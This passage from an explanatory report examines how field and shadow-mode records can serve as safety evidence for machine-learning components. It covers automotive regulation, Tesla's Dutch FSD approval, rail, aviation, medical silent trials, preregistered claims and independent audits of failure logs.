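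This change of unit weakens the requirement. A detector could meet it by recognising every sign in 95 percent of that sign's frames, or by recognising 19 signs in 20 in every frame and never recognising the twentieth. A car relying on the second detector would miss 5 percent of all stop signs. Hawkins combines this requirement with limits on false detections and position errors in a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. A shadow-mode record that counted whole signs would test the original requirement directly.

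The evidence in the example comes from about 52,000 images of German roads, although the car is for British ones. Developers remove the signs that Britain does not use. The images also come from a different camera than the car's, which Hawkins justifies on the grounds that the two cameras have comparable performance and identical resolution. People who did not develop the detector prepare a separate set of images for verification, including some with artificial fog. The chosen network keeps its score above 0.90 up to half the maximum haze. The developers start training with the weights of a network from an autonomous truck, but they claim no credit for the truck's operating record.

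Hawkins covers only part of ISO/PAS 8800, so an assessor could still accept field data. Recordings from the target car on British roads would remove the doubts about the camera and the country.

### The EU's rules for automated driving

Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art where such information exists (Annex II, point 7.1.1). The regulation then requires validation results showing that the system will not increase risk compared with manual driving (Annex III, part 2, point 3.5.5). These results can come from road tests and tests with real users.

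The manufacturer has to show this both for driving as a whole and for each safety-relevant scenario, so a good average is not enough. For example, a detector that missed only three of 30,000 encounters might pass overall but fail the fog scenario if all three misses were in fog.

The field record can support the claim but is not sufficient on its own, because point 4 of the same part requires the authority to verify the system on a track and in real traffic. The authority spot-checks the manufacturer's argument. The manufacturer keeps the detailed analysis and data, and must make them available for inspection and retain them for ten years after production ends.

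The regulation partly covers shadow mode. A manufacturer must declare any automated driving function present in the vehicle at production, even one it has disabled, and the function must meet the requirements before anyone uses it. However, the manufacturer does not have to submit the data that the function recorded in shadow mode.

After approval, reporting becomes compulsory under part 5 of Annex III:

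| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Collision with the system engaged that causes an injury needing medical help, an airbag deployment or damage above a threshold | Without delay |
| Operation outside the ODD, or failure to reach a safe stop when necessary | One month |
| Totals of all listed events, per hour or kilometre | Every year |

The yearly report must also show that field performance is consistent with what the authority assessed before approval. If it is not, the original evidence was wrong or something has changed. The regulation also requires each recorded event to be traceable to the software version in use, and any proven-in-use argument depends on the same traceability.

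The car itself must record events including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, system failures and requests to a remote operator. If the system fails to detect a pedestrian, who then jumps out of the way, the miss may not trigger any of these events. The yearly totals can therefore reveal a rise in collisions, but not a detector's failure probability.

Before March 2026, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of each type a year in the EU under a small-series scheme. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. To qualify, the car must pass tests such as stopping for the smallest person it must be able to detect when that person is behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. The EU added these tests when it allowed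 larger numbers, but did not require a minimum distance driven without failure.

### The new UN rules

The United Nations has prepared similar rules for use worldwide. The first text, draft Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it is not yet in force. The second text, a global technical regulation, is for a wider group that includes the United States, and each country has to incorporate it into its own law. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, asked for public comments and explained that a country can decline to adopt the rules if it gives its reasons.

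According to the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's co-chair of the group that drafted the texts told a UN meeting that the texts depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests. Manufacturers must submit the safety case with its supporting evidence, which could include a field record, according to Connected Automated Driving. They must also show that their test environments, including virtual ones, are credible (UN News, 2026). A carmaker that replays recordings through a retrained detector would therefore probably have to show that the replay reproduces conditions in the car.

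This approach gives manufacturers more freedom than a list of tests but demands more of the authorities. An official can watch a car stop for a dummy, but has to understand the sampling, adjudication and statistics to judge a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters. The monitoring rules are already under revision. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed, among other changes, that manufacturers prepare a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

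### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

No publicly documented approval of an ML component seems to have relied mainly on shadow-mode data. The closest well-documented case is Tesla's FSD Supervised, a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026. The field data came from supervised driving, in which the system controlled the cars, rather than from shadow mode.

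*ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, RDW, 2026) explains why "end-to-end" systems, which use one large ML model to turn sensor data into control signals, do not fit the ordinary rules, UN Regulation 171. Engineers sometimes cannot hold such a system to the regulation's specific limits, and tests of it are difficult to repeat exactly. Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows an exemption for new technology if the manufacturer states why the technology conflicts with the rules, describes the measures that make it at least as safe as the rules would, and presents test results that prove this.

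Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard reports "equivalent or superior safety performance" on measures that include collision rates. Electrek (2026) reports that the test programme covered more than 1.6 million km on EU roads, over 13,000 rides with customers and over 4,500 track scenarios. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the assessment took more than 18 months and used data from 1.8 million km in Europe. RDW compared test cars with the system to recent Teslas without it. It also made more than 1,000 test runs of its own, checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and had its own data experts review the statistical analysis.

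A distance of 1.8 million km is long enough to compare frequent events but not rare ones. If a particular kind of event never occurred over that distance, the simple rule would support an upper limit of one event per 600,000 km at 95 percent confidence. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing cars cause no more deaths than American drivers requires about 440 million km without a fatality. RDW later reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since approval "without any relevant incidents", which is about 5 percent of the 440 million km.

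The record also covers the software and the driver together. If the system overlooks a cyclist and the driver brakes, the kilometre counts as safe. RDW's conclusion is about the same combination. It considers the system at least as safe as other driver assistance because the car monitors the driver closely. The evidence therefore matches the claim, but it would not support a claim about the same software without a driver. That would require judging, for every driver intervention, what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

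RDW's approval was provisional and valid only in the Netherlands. RDW changed Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly, and its slides also provide for assessing how software updates affect the exemptions.

### The dispute over Tesla's data

Outsiders cannot check RDW's comparison, because RDW does not release information that Tesla considers commercially sensitive. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, asked for the evidence six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC also asked whether RDW tested the system at night and in other EU countries, how it monitors safety in the field, and whether it knew of American investigations into how the system handles camera glare and red lights.

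Some of the controversy concerns Tesla's published safety statistics, not the data RDW, the Dutch regulator, used for its approval. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had shown the published statistics to Swedish and Dutch regulators, and that independent researchers described them as misleading marketing. According to Reuters, the Norwegian roads agency, which had reviewed the Dutch data, told drivers that those data make the cars look less safe than the published figures do. RDW maintains that the data it used followed European rules and that it validated how Tesla collected them. The criticism of the published statistics therefore doesn't show that the approval was wrong, but it does show why a manufacturer's summary cannot replace the underlying record.

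Tesla has since published European results. Clubic's *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* reports Tesla's claim of 4.1 times fewer accidents than in manual driving, over 100 million km in five countries between April and August 2026. No independent body has audited the data.

A comparison like this can mislead even if it includes every accident, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. Suppose cars have 1 accident per million km on dry roads and 4 in rain, whether or not the system is on. If 95 percent of the assisted distance but only 60 percent of the manual distance is on dry roads, the assisted rate is 1.15 and the manual rate is 2.2. The system appears to nearly halve the accident rate, although it prevents no accidents. Tesla's Article 39 dashboard separates road types and periods, which removes some of this distortion, and states that it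 can control for differences in exposure only to a limited extent.

Engineers at the testing organisation UTAC evaluated two cars for France so that it would not depend only on Tesla's data. About a dozen countries have followed the Dutch approval. The EU committee that could extend the approval to all member states is due to discuss it on 15 December 2026. An extension needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, with 65 percent of the population. Ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) reports that the national approvals will lapse if the committee rejects the system.

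### Industrial systems

Certifiers of industrial systems have guidance on AI but no finished set of requirements. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. It is a technical report, which gives information rather than requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it.

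A multi-part technical specification, TS 22440, is to follow. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* proposal for part 2 describes guidance with much the same scope. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

The second use in TR 5469, in which a conventional safety envelope protects against the AI, is currently the easiest to certify. The assessor can apply IEC 61508 to the envelope and demand much less of the ML component, whose field record then only has to show how often the envelope will be needed. This works for a robot that can stop when a person enters its cell, but less well for a car, because the envelope itself has to recognise pedestrians.

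### A share of the failure budget for rail

Jens Braband and Hendrik Schäbe's *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving an ML model's errors a share of the maximum rate of dangerous failures that railway standards set for a safety function. Engineers allocate this rate to random hardware failures, such as a broken relay, and deal with software errors through a rigorous development process that has no numerical error rate. Braband and Schäbe point out that many ML models are statistical models, which make errors at some rate even when the developers have done everything right. They would assess the rest of the system as usual.

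Suppose a railway wants an ML component that detects obstacles on the track, and a train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours. The engineers allocate half of the failure budget to the ML component. The table shows the performance it must achieve and the failure-free record needed to support that claim at 95 percent confidence.

| | SIL 1 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget per hour | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
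| Share for the ML component | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200 million |
| Permitted misses per obstacle | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Clean record needed | 600 obstacles | 600,000 obstacles |
| Hours of operation | 600,000 | 600 million |

A fleet of 1,000 trains that each run 5,000 hours a year would need about six weeks to collect the evidence for SIL 1 and 120 years for SIL 4. The proposal removes a formal obstacle, because the standard would no longer have to treat every wrong output as a development error. It does not make the evidence easier to collect, and giving half the budget to something else doubles the record required.

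An engineer who includes a model's errors in the budget must not apply the usual calculation for redundant hardware to them. A second relay greatly reduces the rate of dangerous failures because two relays seldom break at the same moment, but a second copy of a network overlooks the same obstacles as the first.

Under the proposal, a field record could serve as the evidence for the numerical part of the claim, alongside the normal assessment of the development process. Two researchers proposed this, and it is not part of EN 50129.

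### Aviation

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, accepts service experience to a limited extent. Section 12.3.4 lets an applicant use "product service history" as an alternative method to replace some of the normal evidence, if the certification authority agrees. The applicant must show that the earlier environment was relevant, that the software was under configuration control and that users reported problems reliably. Section 12.3.3 gives much less support to reliability models, because the committee did not consider the available methods good enough for the levels of confidence that aviation needs. A long service history can therefore earn credit, but an applicant cannot claim a software level just by calculating a failure rate.

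Service history is better evidence for a navigation unit that has flown unchanged for ten years than for a neural network that developers keep retraining. A log of problems is also of little use to the certification authority if pilots could not tell when the network was wrong.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed separate guidance for ML. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, EASA asks applicants for "learning assurance", a documented process that covers the data, the training and the verification of the finished model. It also expects applicants to record data in service so that they can continue to assess safety after approval, which is the main use of field records in this scheme. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on turning this work into formal specifications and guidance.

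The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, and recommends starting with low-risk uses to gain experience. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods of approval, so an applicant can't yet cite it as a route to approval based on a field record. Its gradual approach resembles the staged release of the pedestrian detector, but experience with a low-risk system in small aircraft is weak evidence of the failure probability of a different network in an airliner. Such experience therefore supports confidence in the method more than in the product.

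### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals use a version of shadow mode called a silent trial. A model makes predictions from current patients' data, but the clinicians treating them do not see its output. Researchers later compare the predictions with the patients' diagnoses or outcomes.

*The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) describes a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants have an obstructed kidney. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction above one without. The model scored 0.90 during development but only 0.50, no better than guessing, in its first silent trial. The infants' ages had changed, obstructions occurred on the left and right sides in different proportions, and the images came in another format. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent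 data.

This is a strong argument for silent trials, since predictions no better than chance harmed no patients. But only the later sets are independent evidence for the corrected model, because the researchers had used the first one to repair it.

Treatment makes it harder to judge whether a warning was correct, just as a driver's braking does. Suppose a silent model warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without treatment. Clinicians recognise 25 of these 40 on their own and treat them in time. The record then shows 15 patients who got worse and 85 apparent false alarms, although only 60 of the warnings were wrong. Missed cases are even harder to identify if patients receive the decisive test only when a doctor already suspects the disease.

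Whether a regulator can accept a silent trial as evidence depends on the claim. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised many image-analysis products on the basis of their accuracy on stored images, so a silent trial on new patients could in principle support a claim about accuracy, but not a claim that patients benefit, because nobody acts on the output during the trial. The FDA has no separate approval route for silent trials, but its guidance on real-world evidence lets manufacturers submit data from routine care if the data are relevant and reliable. In the EU, Article 61 of the Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence for the intended use, which a silent trial can help provide, and part B of Annex XIV requires manufacturers to keep collecting clinical data after release.

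American law also partly addresses the problem of retraining. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For the pedestrian detector, a similar plan could require a clean replay of reserved encounters before each update.

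### Fixing the claim in advance

A field record gives an assessor practical advantages over an expert's opinion because it comes from real use, another person can count the failures again, and later data can contradict it. RDW could check Tesla's collection process and repeat the analysis. These advantages disappear if the manufacturer can adjust the claim to fit the data. This is tempting because anyone can enter a number of encounters into a simple formula and get an impressive bound.

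A carmaker is much more likely to find a period without misses if it chooses the period after collecting the data. Suppose its detector misses 2 pedestrians in 10,000, twice the carmaker's limit. If the carmaker specifies a period of 30,000 encounters beforehand, the chance of no misses is only 0.25 percent. If it instead collects data for ten years and then looks for any run of 30,000 encounters without a miss, the chance of finding one is about 13 percent. For a detector exactly at the limit, the chance rises from 5 percent to about 80 percent.

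Medical researchers are used to fixing these choices before they see the results. In a trial with 900 participants at primary-care clinics, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested a system that screens for diabetic eye disease. They locked the software and specified beforehand that it had to find more than 85 percent of cases and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of people without the disease. It achieved 87.2 and 90.7 percent, and the FDA authorised it in 2018. If the researchers had chosen the thresholds afterwards, readers could not have known whether 87.2 percent was a success.

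The carmaker could file a similar plan with the assessor before the shadow-mode year begins. The plan would specify the detector version, the ODD, the start and end dates, what counts as a timely report, how uncertain verdicts are treated, and the bound to be demonstrated. If the carmaker later has a good reason to depart from the plan, it can report both the result under the original plan and the result under the changed one.

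### Auditing the failures

A plan does not help if failures disappear from the record, and the manufacturer usually holds all the data. EU rules provide some protection. Authorities can request the data behind a manufacturer's reports, and manufacturers are expected to disclose any pre-processing. The safety management system needs a certificate, which lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must show that it carries out periodic independent audits, for example every two years. However, these audits are internal and check whether the company follows its processes. They can therefore miss failures that occur even when the company follows them, such as an adjudication process that overlooks half-hidden pedestrians.

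Section 17 of UL 4600 requires independent assessment of the safety case, but an assessor who reads the argument may never open a recording. For a proven-in-use claim, someone independent has to recheck a sample of the verdicts.

A random sample of encounters is a poor way to find failures missing from the log. If the detector missed 30 pedestrians in 30,000 encounters and the carmaker recorded none of them, an auditor who checks 300 random encounters has only about a 26 percent chance of finding one. The auditor can do better by concentrating on difficult conditions and by comparing the log with sources outside the carmaker's control, such as insurance claims and police reports. These sources reveal very little in shadow mode, because the driver prevents most of the accidents.

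The auditor can also test the reviewers. The auditor selects 60 encounters in which the detector reported the pedestrian in time, deletes those reports from a copy of the log, and mixes these cases with the others. If the reviewers mark all 60 as misses, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 95 percent of such cases. But the detector found these pedestrians, so they are probably easier to see than the ones it really misses. The auditor should also add staged encounters with people who are partly hidden or wear dark clothing, and report the two results separately.

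The auditor also has to know that the log is complete. The carmaker could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's data as they arrive, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The carmaker could then keep the recordings confidential but could not remove one later without being detected. This protects only the data that reached the carmaker, so the auditor would still have to check on sample cars that the triggers worked and that the cars sent everything they were supposed to.
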